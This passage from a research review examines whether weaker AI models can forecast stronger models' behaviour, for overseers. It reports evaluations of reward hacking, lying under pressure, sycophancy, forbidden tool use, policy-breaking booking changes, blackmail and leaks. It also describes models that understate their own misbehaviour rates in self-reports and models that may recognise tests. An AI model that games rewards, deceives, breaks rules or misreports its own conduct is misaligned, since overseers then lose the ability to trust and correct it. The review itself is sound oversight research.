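model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with the cross-model mean / noise ceiling)²

If the cross-model mean correlates with a target's behaviour at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the ratio is 0.75 and its square is 0.56, so 44% of the measurable variation between conditions is specific to that target. Self-knowledge could explain at most this share, which would presumably shrink if the pool included more models like the target.

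| Evaluation | What the rate counts | Model-specific share | Cross-model mean | Analyst, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Correct exam answers | about 0.04 | +0.83 | +0.19 |
| Reward hacking | Choices of a wrong option that earns more points | about 0.10 | +0.89 | +0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned under pushback | intermediate | +0.67 | +0.37 |
| MASK | Lies told under pressure | intermediate | +0.73 | +0.66 |
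| PropensityBench | Use of a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | +0.46 | +0.35 |
| Airline transfers | Customers handed over to a human | 0.69 | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| DiscrimEval | Gap in favourable decisions between demographic groups | 0.76 | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| Airline policy | Forbidden changes to a booking | about 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting a person die | not reported | +0.30 | not run |

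Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, so there is almost nothing specific to a particular model to predict. They differ much more in the two airline tests, where the model acts as a customer-service agent with a policy of about 1,300 words and working access to a simulated booking system. The customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids, and nothing in the system blocks the forbidden change. Some models give in to one kind of demand and some to another, and knowing where other models gave in does not help forecast where the next one will.

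Claude Sonnet 4 did no better on the policy test, even when given the target's own record. The targets scored +0.15 when predicting themselves from the same records. The best method, averaging other models' predictions about themselves, scored +0.24. All of these scores are low, perhaps partly because the predictor was shown at most the opening of a task that could run to 40 steps.

The figure of −0.09 is unreliable because the test contained only seven conditions, and two unrelated lists of seven numbers often correlate at 0.4 or more in either direction. In the development data, the cross-model mean scored +0.32 on the same evaluation. Some of the seven conditions were requests to change a flight, which Blandfort and Pawar had deliberately excluded from the development data, so the analyst had no record of how its targets handled them. It is safer to conclude that shared behaviour predicts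 violations of the airline policy weakly at best.

Even without that one figure, the cross-model mean does best across the nine evaluations on the text-only tests with an exam format, and worst on bias and the agentic tasks. So a weak predictor that has learned how AI models usually behave will look competent until the target behaves unusually, which is when an overseer would most want a warning.

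### Flattering self-reports

Blandfort and Pawar found that asking the stronger model directly, rather than relying on weaker models' poor forecasts, adds a bias. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. When the models could see the exact questions, the difference was nine points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, asking models about themselves raised the rates they gave.

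The wording of the question changed the kind of answer the small models gave. They answered exactly zero 72% of the time to questions worded as "would you", which reads as a statement of policy. When the question was about AI agents in general, only 49% of answers were zero and the rest were graded estimates. Describing the behaviour more explicitly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated its reward hacking rate at 75% on average from a vague description, and at 0% when the description made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

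A self-report can make a model look better than it is and still be a more accurate forecast than the model's answer to the general question. On reward hacking, self-reports were two points too low, while estimates of the general rate, used as forecasts of the model's own rate, were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, the typical error was 25 points for the self-report and 27 for the general question. The general question removes most of the downward bias but doesn't make individual forecasts more accurate. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so they present it as descriptive.

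The reluctance can extend to forecasts of other models. On PropensityBench, every small model predicted that no named model would ever use the forbidden tool, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave graded answers to the same questions. A weak predictor may therefore give an overseer poor forecasts because of how its developer trained it to talk about misconduct, even if it has some information about what the target would do.

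Greater capability did not detectably improve self-knowledge. On the four text-only evaluations, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the small models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, models that were more accurate on the exam questions tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance. The frontier models' forecasts from the exact questions fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own behaviour.

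Other researchers have found the same weakness with personality-style questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between 25 models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of how they behaved. Human and automated raters agreed at 0.51, so the models' behaviour had some consistency to describe. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is more favourable to self-reports, but only when the question is about a specific behaviour, the model answers in the same session in which it acts, and the behaviour doesn't depend on context. An overseer forecasting behaviour in an untested situation can rarely meet those conditions.

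### Finetuning moves the target

Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour to predict how readily they say yes. They measured this as how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. This difference varies a good deal between models, so general knowledge is little help in predicting it.

Training raised the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts and its own gaps in new categories from +0.46 to +0.93. But it also changed the behaviour itself, moving Llama's gap by 27 points on average and Gemma 4 31B's by five. A record of the model made before training is therefore out of date once training ends, and a second round of training on a fresh record could change the behaviour again.

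The researchers say that the finetuned Llama partly describes the original model. Their reported correlations support this pattern better for Qwen2.5 72B, whose forecasts correlated more strongly with its old gaps (+0.95) than with its new ones (+0.85). For Llama, the columns as labelled show the reverse, with correlations of +0.74 for the old gaps and +0.93 for the new ones.

Other evidence also suggests that models' self-descriptions can change when their behaviour does. Binder and colleagues saw this in forecasts about single prompts. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), the unmodified models rated their own misalignment at 0.04 on average, compared with 0.90 for a GPT-4.1 finetuned into misalignment on trivia and 0.39 for one finetuned on code. A broad shift towards harmful behaviour may be much easier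 for a model to report than the specific conditions in which it misbehaves.

Blandfort and Pawar also show that finetuning can exaggerate how much a model appears to have learned about itself. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its demographic bias rose by 0.41. The cross-model mean's correlation with Gemma's behaviour also rose, by 0.12, although that mean does not use Gemma's self-reports. It rose because training had made Gemma behave more like other models, which made it easier to predict. Only the remaining 0.29 can reflect something Gemma learned about itself.

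No model improved consistently across the main evaluations, however, and training on questions about single prompts, in the style of Binder and colleagues, barely changed forecasts of rates. The researchers hypothesise that a model computes its reply to one prompt internally and can learn to report on it, but does not represent its rate over many situations anywhere while it answers. They did not examine the models' internal activity.

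A weaker outside predictor avoids part of this problem. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on GPT-5.5's record would not change GPT-5.5, so the forecasts would go out of date only when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5.

### Forecasting what an update will do

If updates make records obsolete, forecasting an update's effects in advance would help. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had forecasters use data from weaker models to predict such effects in stronger ones. Each question was whether finetuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a failure such as deception or sycophancy significantly more common. They ranked 17 models on a public capability index and built forecasters with data from the 12 weaker ones. They kept the five strongest, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for the test, which also used datasets the forecasters had not seen.

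A forecaster's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Frontier models that only read the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Target models forecasting their own change scored below 0.5.

The method Chen and colleagues propose reached 0.80. GPT-5 inspects the dataset, and a reader model rates how strongly the examples push towards the specific failure and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple formula, fitted to the 12 weaker models, combines those ratings with how often the weaker models showed the failure after training and how often the target model already showed it. On a test set split evenly between increases and non-increases, the method was right 70% of the time.

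It also beat a forecaster that received a table of what happened to weaker models after training on the same data. The dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, which suggests that strong and weak models often respond to bad data in similar ways. This is encouraging for forecasts from weaker models, but GPT-5, which reads the dataset, is a later model than GPT-4.1, so the weak-to-strong step is in the formula and its data. The failures are also choices among four written answers, which Chen and colleagues call a proxy for open-ended behaviour.

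### Rare behaviour and untested settings

Blandfort and Pawar's method can't score forecasts about a target model that never misbehaves. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 20 attempts at each of the 24 agentic misalignment conditions. A forecast of zero throughout would have been exactly right, but the researchers had to leave these results out because there was no variation to predict. The most dangerous failures of frontier models may well be rare, and correlations across a few dozen conditions provide little information about them.

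Blandfort and Pawar add that they can't tell whether a frontier model behaved well because it recognised a test. They used only public evaluations, which the models may have seen in training. Any such exposure should have made self-prediction easier, which strengthens the finding that it is weak. They tried only low levels of reasoning, and the cost of long agentic runs limited how many conditions they could measure. They committed to 13 claims in writing before scoring the final test, of which nine held, one partly held and three failed. One of the three was that frontier models have no meaningful advantage in self-report, which Blandfort and Pawar had to weaken to "no detectable advantage".

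Another method ran the target on invented scenarios that resembled the real test. It was the most expensive method and scored only +0.14 overall. On agentic misalignment, however, it scored +0.56, higher than every other method. That score fell to +0.27 when the model that wrote the scenarios could see the real test prompts. That model copied the format of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that led targets to misbehave.

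Simulation seems to work better with material closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later seen in production. For a forecast of one reply in 10,000, a fivefold error would mean a true rate of one in 2,000 or one in 50,000. That is precise enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but the method requires running the stronger model, so it can't be used before that model exists.

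## Using a small model's own answers to forecast a larger model's

When the stronger model is too expensive to run, or doesn't exist yet, the cheapest way to forecast its answers is to run a smaller model and assume the larger one would do the same. Engineers use this kind of projection deliberately to guess a large model's next words, flag the answers it probably got wrong, choose test questions for it and compare sets of training data.

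### Speculative decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a full run of the model. But a large model can check several tokens written by another model in about the time it takes to write one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this to make large models two to three times faster. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large target model calculates in a single run how likely it was to write each one. The target model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the draft model continues from there.

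If the target gives a proposed word at least as much probability as the draft did, it always accepts the word. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the target's probability divided by the draft's. The overall chance that the target accepts a proposed word is then

acceptance probability = sum over all words of min(target's probability, draft's probability)

Suppose there are three possible next words. The target gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the draft gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The draft proposes the first word half the time, and the target always accepts it. It proposes the second word 40% of the time, and the target accepts half of those proposals. It proposes the third word 10% of the time, and the target always accepts it. The acceptance probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

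In the other 20% of cases, the replacement is always the first word, because it is the only one the draft proposed too rarely. This raises its share from 0.5 to 0.7. The final text therefore follows the target's probabilities exactly, even with a poor draft model, which only slows generation.

*LK Losses* (2026) points out that the acceptance probability reaches 1 only when the two models give every word the same probability. Its average over a text therefore measures how closely the small model matches the large one, word by word. Even a trivial predictor scores above zero. Leviathan and colleagues used a bigram model, a table that picks each word based only on the word before it, as the draft model for a translation model with 11 billion parameters. The larger model accepted about 20% of its proposals.

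### Agreement on words and on choices

Real draft models do much better. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) paired a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model from the same family and ran both on 500 maths problems. In a 100-problem subset, the acceptance probability averaged about 0.92. It did not fall as the reasoning grew longer, and was slightly higher in the second half of a solution than in the first.

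This is less impressive as forecasting than it sounds, because the draft model predicts at most five words before the target model corrects it. If each word independently had a 92% chance of matching, the draft model would get an entire 50-word passage right about once in 65 attempts.

The acceptance rate also varied widely between kinds of word. The target accepted numbers and mathematical operators at least 93% of the time. It accepted words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which a reasoning model uses when it begins to question what it has just written, 79% of the time. That rate fell to 44% when the draft was a Qwen model of the same size that Meng counts as a different family. These words are a small part of the text, but they often mark the point where the target either continues with an approach or reconsiders it. Meng trained the draft with extra weight on uncertain points like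 these, but the target accepted no more words per round than before.

Other studies show that an acceptance rate measured in one setting can't be carried over to another. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, used a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter target model, and found that the type of task predicted acceptance better than how far ahead the draft model was guessing. Chat had the highest acceptance rate even though its wording was the least certain. Rates for later words in a draft also need correcting. According to *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026), the target model reaches the fourth word only if it has accepted the first three, which happens mostly in easy passages.

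The best evidence that agreement on words is a poor guide to agreement on consequential choices comes from Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*. They took 7.6 million tokens that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written in reply to maths, coding and general questions, and checked which token a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family would have written at each point. The two models differed on only 11% of tokens. Yet when each worked alone on AIME, a difficult maths competition, their final answers differed on 45% of the questions, and the large model's accuracy was 4.8 times the small model's.

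To find out which differences mattered, the researchers let the large model continue from the small model's token to the end of the sentence, then used a third model to check whether the meaning had changed. More than half of the differences were harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". The others, 4.9% of all tokens, changed the reasoning. In one example, the large model wrote that 9999² was hard to calculate and began to rewrite it, while the small model's next token led directly to a wrong number.

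On maths questions, the small model would have taken the reasoning in another direction at 2.8% of tokens, or at about 28 tokens in a 1,000-token solution. One such difference may be enough to change the answer. When the large model supplied those tokens, the two models together solved 16 of 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved alone.

A standard measure of the small model's uncertainty was, on average, 3.8 times as high at these places as at other tokens. So a small model's uncertainty helps predict where the large model will do something different, though not what it will do.

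### Using a weaker model's confidence

A small model's uncertainty can also help forecast whether a large model's answer is correct. In 2023, users could not see the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers, so they had to ask it how confident it was. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) instead gave the same questions to Llama 2 70B and used the probability it assigned to its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer. Llama 2 did not see GPT-4's answer and sometimes chose a different one. Across the 12 sets of questions, Llama 2's accuracy was about 59%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-4.

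The main measure was AUC, here the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. It is calculated by ranking the answers from most to least confident and averaging the accuracy of the top 1%, the top 2% and so on up to all of them. If three of four answers are right and the wrong one ranks last, the accuracies of the top one, two, three and four answers are 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, which average 94%. If the wrong one ranks first, they are 0%, 50%, 67% and 75%, which average 48%.

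A random order would on average score the same as the model's ordinary accuracy, which gives GPT-4 a baseline of 73.5%. A perfect order would score about 96% if GPT-4 were equally accurate on all 12 sets. The table also gives AUROC, the measure Chen and colleagues used. Here it is the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one.

| Source of confidence in GPT-4's answers | Average AUC | Average AUROC |
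|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.5% | 50% |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 2 70B's probability for its own answer | 82.1% | 65.7% |
| Both combined | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2's probability combined with GPT-4's confidence over repeated samples | 84.6% | 74.1% |

Llama 2's probabilities had a higher AUC than GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of the 12 sets. Their average AUROCs were almost equal, and neither was good. Combining the two worked better because they made different mistakes.

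Llama 2 helped in large part because GPT-4 stated its confidence so coarsely. GPT-4 gave the same figure, 0.9, for half of the questions and used only eight different values, so most of its answers could not be ranked against one another. Using Llama 2 only to break these ties produced 86% of the AUC gain from the best mixture. GPT-4's hidden probabilities might well have beaten Llama 2's. For both Llama 2 and an older OpenAI model, the model's probabilities were far more informative than the confidence it stated in words.

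Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the result to the same questions being difficult for both models. Llama 2 was less confident on questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, even when Llama 2 couldn't answer them itself. GPT-4's correctness correlated at 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's and at 0.19 with Llama 2 13B's. Even the 13B model, which answered only 47% of the questions correctly, was about as useful for predicting whether GPT-4 was right as GPT-4's stated confidence.

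### Predictors trained on records of correctness

Later work trained the predictor instead of relying on its untrained confidence. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, finetuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU questions. Qwen was the stronger model, scoring 83.5% on MMLU to Llama's 78.3%. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama, the weaker model, also predicted Qwen's correctness about as well as Qwen did.

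Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little self-knowledge about whether their answers are correct. The two reported accuracies are weak evidence for this. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting that it would be right would have scored about the same as both trained models. If neither model beats this baseline, comparing them can't show whether one has more information about Llama than the other.

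The capability gap mattered when the predictors could also read the target's answer. Qwen then judged the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen knowing more of the right answers.

A small model can partly overcome this disadvantage with training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and tested how well it could tell which of their answers were right. Its predictions were correct 83.6% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, a model more than three times its size. Gemma answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have been 78.8% accurate. Qwen closed about 23% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Gemma's judgements of its own answers were correct 78.9% of the time, almost the same as the baseline.

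A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on Gemma's record reached 79.6%, less than the predictor trained on all eight records. The latter therefore seems to have learned a good deal about Gemma from other models' records, as we would expect if the same questions are hard for different models. But it also saw eight times as many examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

In these tests, the small model read the target's full answer, which averaged about 200 tokens, before judging it, so the task was closer to grading than to forecasting. Xiao and colleagues found that the answer's wording contributed substantially to the predictor's accuracy, but an overseer who needs a forecast before the target replies would not have that wording. Predictors also transferred less well to new datasets than to new target models, so their accuracy depends partly on the questions being of a familiar kind.

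### Choosing what to test

A small model's forecasts can be useful even when they are too inaccurate to rely on. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses such forecasts to choose which questions to include in a test. The method is for evaluators who have many questions but can get the correct answers to only a few hundred.

Evaluators usually choose those questions at random. In active testing, a small surrogate model estimates the correct answers, and the evaluator more often picks questions where the target's predictions differ from the surrogate's. These questions would make the target look worse than it is, so the evaluator gives less weight to questions that were more likely to be picked. A poor surrogate makes the corrected estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average.

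The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter one. Across four text-classification tasks and several targets and surrogates, the error in estimated performance was a median of 32% lower than with random selection. Llama 2 models were also useful for testing the newer Gemma 3 4B. One combination did poorly, on a dataset where many of the reference answers were wrong.

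The researchers also tried choosing questions without running the target. They used the surrogate's predictions in place of the target's, which in practice meant picking the questions where the surrogate's predictions were least certain. This still selected questions well. It is projection, but a wrong guess about the target does limited harm because the evaluator then runs the target on every chosen question. An overseer could use weak forecasts of misbehaviour in the same way if the stronger model is available to test.

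### Prompts and training data

Developers sometimes choose a prompt for a large model by testing several versions on a small one. To ask where people were born, for instance, they might compare "What is the birthplace of X?" with nine other wordings and keep the one that gives the small model the highest accuracy. That wording is often, but not always, the best for the larger model too. Researchers call this a shared prompt preference, but "preference" here refers to which wording produces the most correct answers, not to a choice the model makes.

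Small models can also help forecast how training data will affect large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of various sizes on ten different collections of text and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct text. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, although training the small ones took 175 times less computation.

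This held even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than random guesses. Their loss still showed which training data brought them closer to the correct answer, even though they couldn't yet choose it. A model that can't do a task can therefore still be used to forecast how a change in training will affect a larger model's performance on it.

The agreement was weaker on SQuAD, which tests answering questions from a passage, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. The smallest models, trained with 1/370 of the computation used for the largest, forecast those two poorly. Even the largest models were tiny by present standards, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for a frontier model.

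Training settings also affect these forecasts. A dataset that looks best when every small model is trained the same way may not be the best once developers have tuned a large model's training settings for it. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* compared 23 ways of preparing data and found that rankings based on small models were much more reliable when each training step changed the models less.

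### Why small and large models agree

The models agree partly because some questions, such as those that require a long calculation or an obscure fact, are harder for almost any model. A small model's uncertainty therefore helps predict how a large model will do, even if the two have little else in common.

But shared difficulty doesn't explain why two models choose the same wrong answer. Similar training is a likely reason, and sometimes one model is partly built from another. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of them a vision model based on a relative of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.9% for a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection. Most models are also prone to choosing certain wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the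 models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* calculates its accuracy-corrected measure of similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two unrelated models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

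The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions than on easier ones, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains why more accurate models are more alike. Because they compared models of similar accuracy, the result supports using one strong model to forecast another, but doesn't show that weak models resemble strong ones.

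### Where projection must fail

The weak-to-strong experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* give an idea of how often projection fails because the larger model is more capable. The experiments paired models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, finetuned for the tasks, with models of 7 to 9 billion. The published averages imply that, when both had learned from correct answers, the stronger model alone was right on about 10% of the questions, and the weaker model alone on about 3%. Projection would therefore have been wrong on at least about 13% of the questions.

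A small model's confidence also becomes a less useful predictor as the target model improves, though more gradually. Suppose a small model is confident about 60 of 100 questions and unsure about 40. An older target gets 28 of those 40 wrong, so the small model's doubt is a useful warning. A newer target gets only four of the same 40 wrong, so nine out of ten warnings are false alarms.

The results of Shrivastava and colleagues fit this pattern. The AUROC of Llama 2 70B's confidence was 70.8% for GPT-3.5, 67.1% for Claude v1.3 and 65.7% for GPT-4, listed from the least to the most accurate model. Three targets are too few to establish a trend. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, Llama 2's confidence separated GPT-4's right and wrong answers little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 54%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4's own stated confidence. One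 possible reason is that a weaker model can assign high confidence to a popular falsehood that a stronger one avoids.

A model that uses its own answers to judge other models can rank them in the wrong order. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Qwen2.5 72B graded written answers from its own knowledge. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's received higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

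Combining many weaker models doesn't solve the problem when they make the same mistakes. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%, so the majority must have differed from the best model on at least 6% of the questions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't identify which one.

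Preferences are also harder to forecast because there is no correct answer for both models to approach as they improve. Two models will make the same choice between profit and honesty only if their training has given them similar leanings. This may be why Llama 70B forecast GPT-4o's choices in such dilemmas so poorly, and why the cross-model mean worked better on exam-style tests than on bias or customer-service tasks. A small model's confidence is also less useful as a warning for preferences. Low confidence on a factual question suggests that the question is hard, but on a question of preference the small model may be very confident in a choice that the larger model would reject.

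## Whether stronger models have stable preferences to predict

A small model could learn a larger model's preferences from a record of the larger model's choices instead of projecting its own preferences onto it, but this only works if the larger model's preferences are stable. If a model's choice between two options changes with the wording or setting of the question, its past choices are of little use in predicting its next one.

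In studies by several research groups, capable models choose very consistently within a single question format. The results are much less consistent when researchers change the format or look at what a model does rather than what it says it prefers.

### From repeated choices to utilities

Researchers usually measure preferences by forced choice. They show the model two options, ask which it prefers, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. Many models favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers ask in both orders and repeat the question to see how often the model picks each option. They then look for the utilities that best reproduce those frequencies under a formula such as

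probability of choosing an option = exp(its utility) / sum of exp(utility) over all the options

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose that writing a poem has a utility of 1.39 for some model and checking a spreadsheet has a utility of 0. Since exp(1.39) is about 4 and exp(0) is 1, the model should choose the poem with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. In practice the researcher works backwards. A model that chose the poem 80 times in 100 would get a difference of 1.39 between the two utilities.

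Only differences between utilities matter, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. The forum post *do llms have stable preferences* fixed the scale by giving opting out a rating of 0.

A forecaster can use utilities to predict choices that nobody has asked the model about. Suppose the same model prefers the spreadsheet to sorting emails 80% of the time. Sorting emails then has a utility of −1.39, and the formula predicts that the model will prefer the poem to the emails 94% of the time. If the model usually picks the emails instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of utilities can reproduce all three preferences. Researchers therefore measure coherence by fitting utilities to some pairs and predicting the model's choices on the rest.

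Buchanan and Foster (2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*) point out that a language model picks its next token by the same formula. The network gives every token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature and converts them into probabilities. When the answer is a single letter, the scores for "A" and "B" therefore serve as utilities. Researchers can read these scores directly from an open model but have to estimate them from a closed one's repeated answers.

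### Coherence and capability

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Their formula was slightly different because it let each outcome's utility vary randomly around an average, and they measured capability with the MMLU exam.

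Models with higher MMLU scores had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. These models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Random choices would be circular in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible ways to answer three pairs are circular.

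Newer models are at least as coherent, but capability seems to matter less among them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven recent models and outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The figure was 93.6% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B, 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 95.6% for Qwen3.6-Plus, the most coherent model. Coherence may therefore stop rising once models are modestly capable, as Mayne and colleagues found for the usefulness of explanations.

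A single scale of utilities can also be too simple, as the title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests. The paper's experiments included choices between jokes and choices of whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. Suppose a model ranks options in the order A, B, C 60% of the time and C, B, A the other 40%. It prefers A to B, and B to C, 60% of the time each. From these figures, the formula would predict that it prefers A to C 69% of the time, but the true figure is also 60%. A forecaster would do better to work out which ranking the model is using on a given occasion.

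### Acting on a threshold

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives a more direct reason to think that coherence helps a forecaster, although it deals with beliefs rather than preferences. Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas. They had to judge whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment would turn out. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision. The researchers used a model's answers to one kind of question to infer its apparent degree of belief in each case, expressed as a single number, and then used that number to predict the model's answers to the other kind.

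A perfectly consistent model would say yes whenever its belief was above some threshold and no whenever it was below. The researchers allowed for less consistent models with a formula equivalent to

log-odds of saying yes = steepness × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

Suppose the threshold is 20% and the model's belief is 35%. The model answers yes 68% of the time if the steepness is 1, and 98% of the time if it is 5. At the higher steepness, a forecaster who knows the belief can be nearly certain of the decision. Models that ranked higher on a public capability index came closer to acting on a sharp threshold.

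Stronger models were also easier to measure. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' thresholds for saying yes shifted when the researchers reworded the same decision. For example, these models often needed a stronger belief if the question presented the decision as a bet.

It is unclear how far these results apply to preferences. A threshold does reflect a preference, because a model that gives more weight to avoiding a missed illness than to avoiding an unnecessary test should have a low threshold. But only one of the 13 decisions in each case left this trade-off to the model. The other 12 came with instructions about the threshold, the seriousness of errors or the terms of a bet, so the results mostly show that strong models follow such instructions consistently.

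Reasoning also makes a model's answers harder to predict. In a separate test, two models wrote out their reasoning about a case several times and stated a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences in the written reasoning, which a predictor that sees only the case can't foresee.

### Whether strong models want the same things

Mazeika and colleagues also claim that models' utilities become more alike as capability grows. They compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that those with the highest MMLU scores were the most similar. They suggest this is probably because the models learned from overlapping text. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* likewise describes preferences as "generally pretty similar across models".

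Like shared mistakes, this similarity would help strong models predict each other, but it would not necessarily help a weak model predict a strong one.

Measurement noise could also produce some of the convergence. Less coherent models give noisier utilities, and noise lowers the correlation between two models even if their underlying preferences are the same:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

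Two strong models can appear to agree much more than two weak models only because their measurements are more reliable. Reliability here is the correlation between repeat measurements of the same model. If the true correlation within each pair is 0.9, the measured correlation would be 0.45 for weak models with a reliability of 0.5 each, and 0.86 for strong models with a reliability of 0.95 each.

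### Risk preferences in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster found large differences in how models trade risk against reward. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. They summarised each model's choices with one number, its risk aversion:

utility = expected return − risk aversion × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

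All 12 models were averse to risk, but the most averse had a value nearly four times that of the least averse (0.0114 against 0.0031). Capability doesn't explain the spread, since the models at both extremes, Ministral 3 from Mistral and Qwen3 from Alibaba, have 8 billion parameters.

Models from the same family did not always agree either. The two Qwen3 models had almost identical risk aversion, but GPT-4o's was 0.007 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's was 0.004. The two GPT models would therefore tend to choose differently between portfolio A (5% return, 10% standard deviation) and portfolio B (12% return, 35% standard deviation). For GPT-4o, A has a utility of 4.1 and B 2.4, compared with 4.5 and 6.5 for GPT-4o mini. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how decisively each model acts on such differences in utility. Their estimates imply that GPT-4o would choose A about 66% of the time and GPT-4o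 mini would choose B about 73% of the time. If GPT-4o mini predicted that GPT-4o would also choose B, it would be right only about a third of the time.

Projection would still work on easy choices, because every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Errors would occur mainly when those two goals conflict, which is also when a forecast is most useful.

The strength of a preference was less stable than its direction. Under the choice formula, a third option shouldn't affect the odds between the other two, because the denominator cancels out. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both often changed those odds. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a more than fivefold change. Position also affected choices. When the two portfolios were identical, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several other models almost always chose the same letter. A forecaster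 who knows the utilities but not how the question lists the options will get many close choices wrong.

### From preferences to actions

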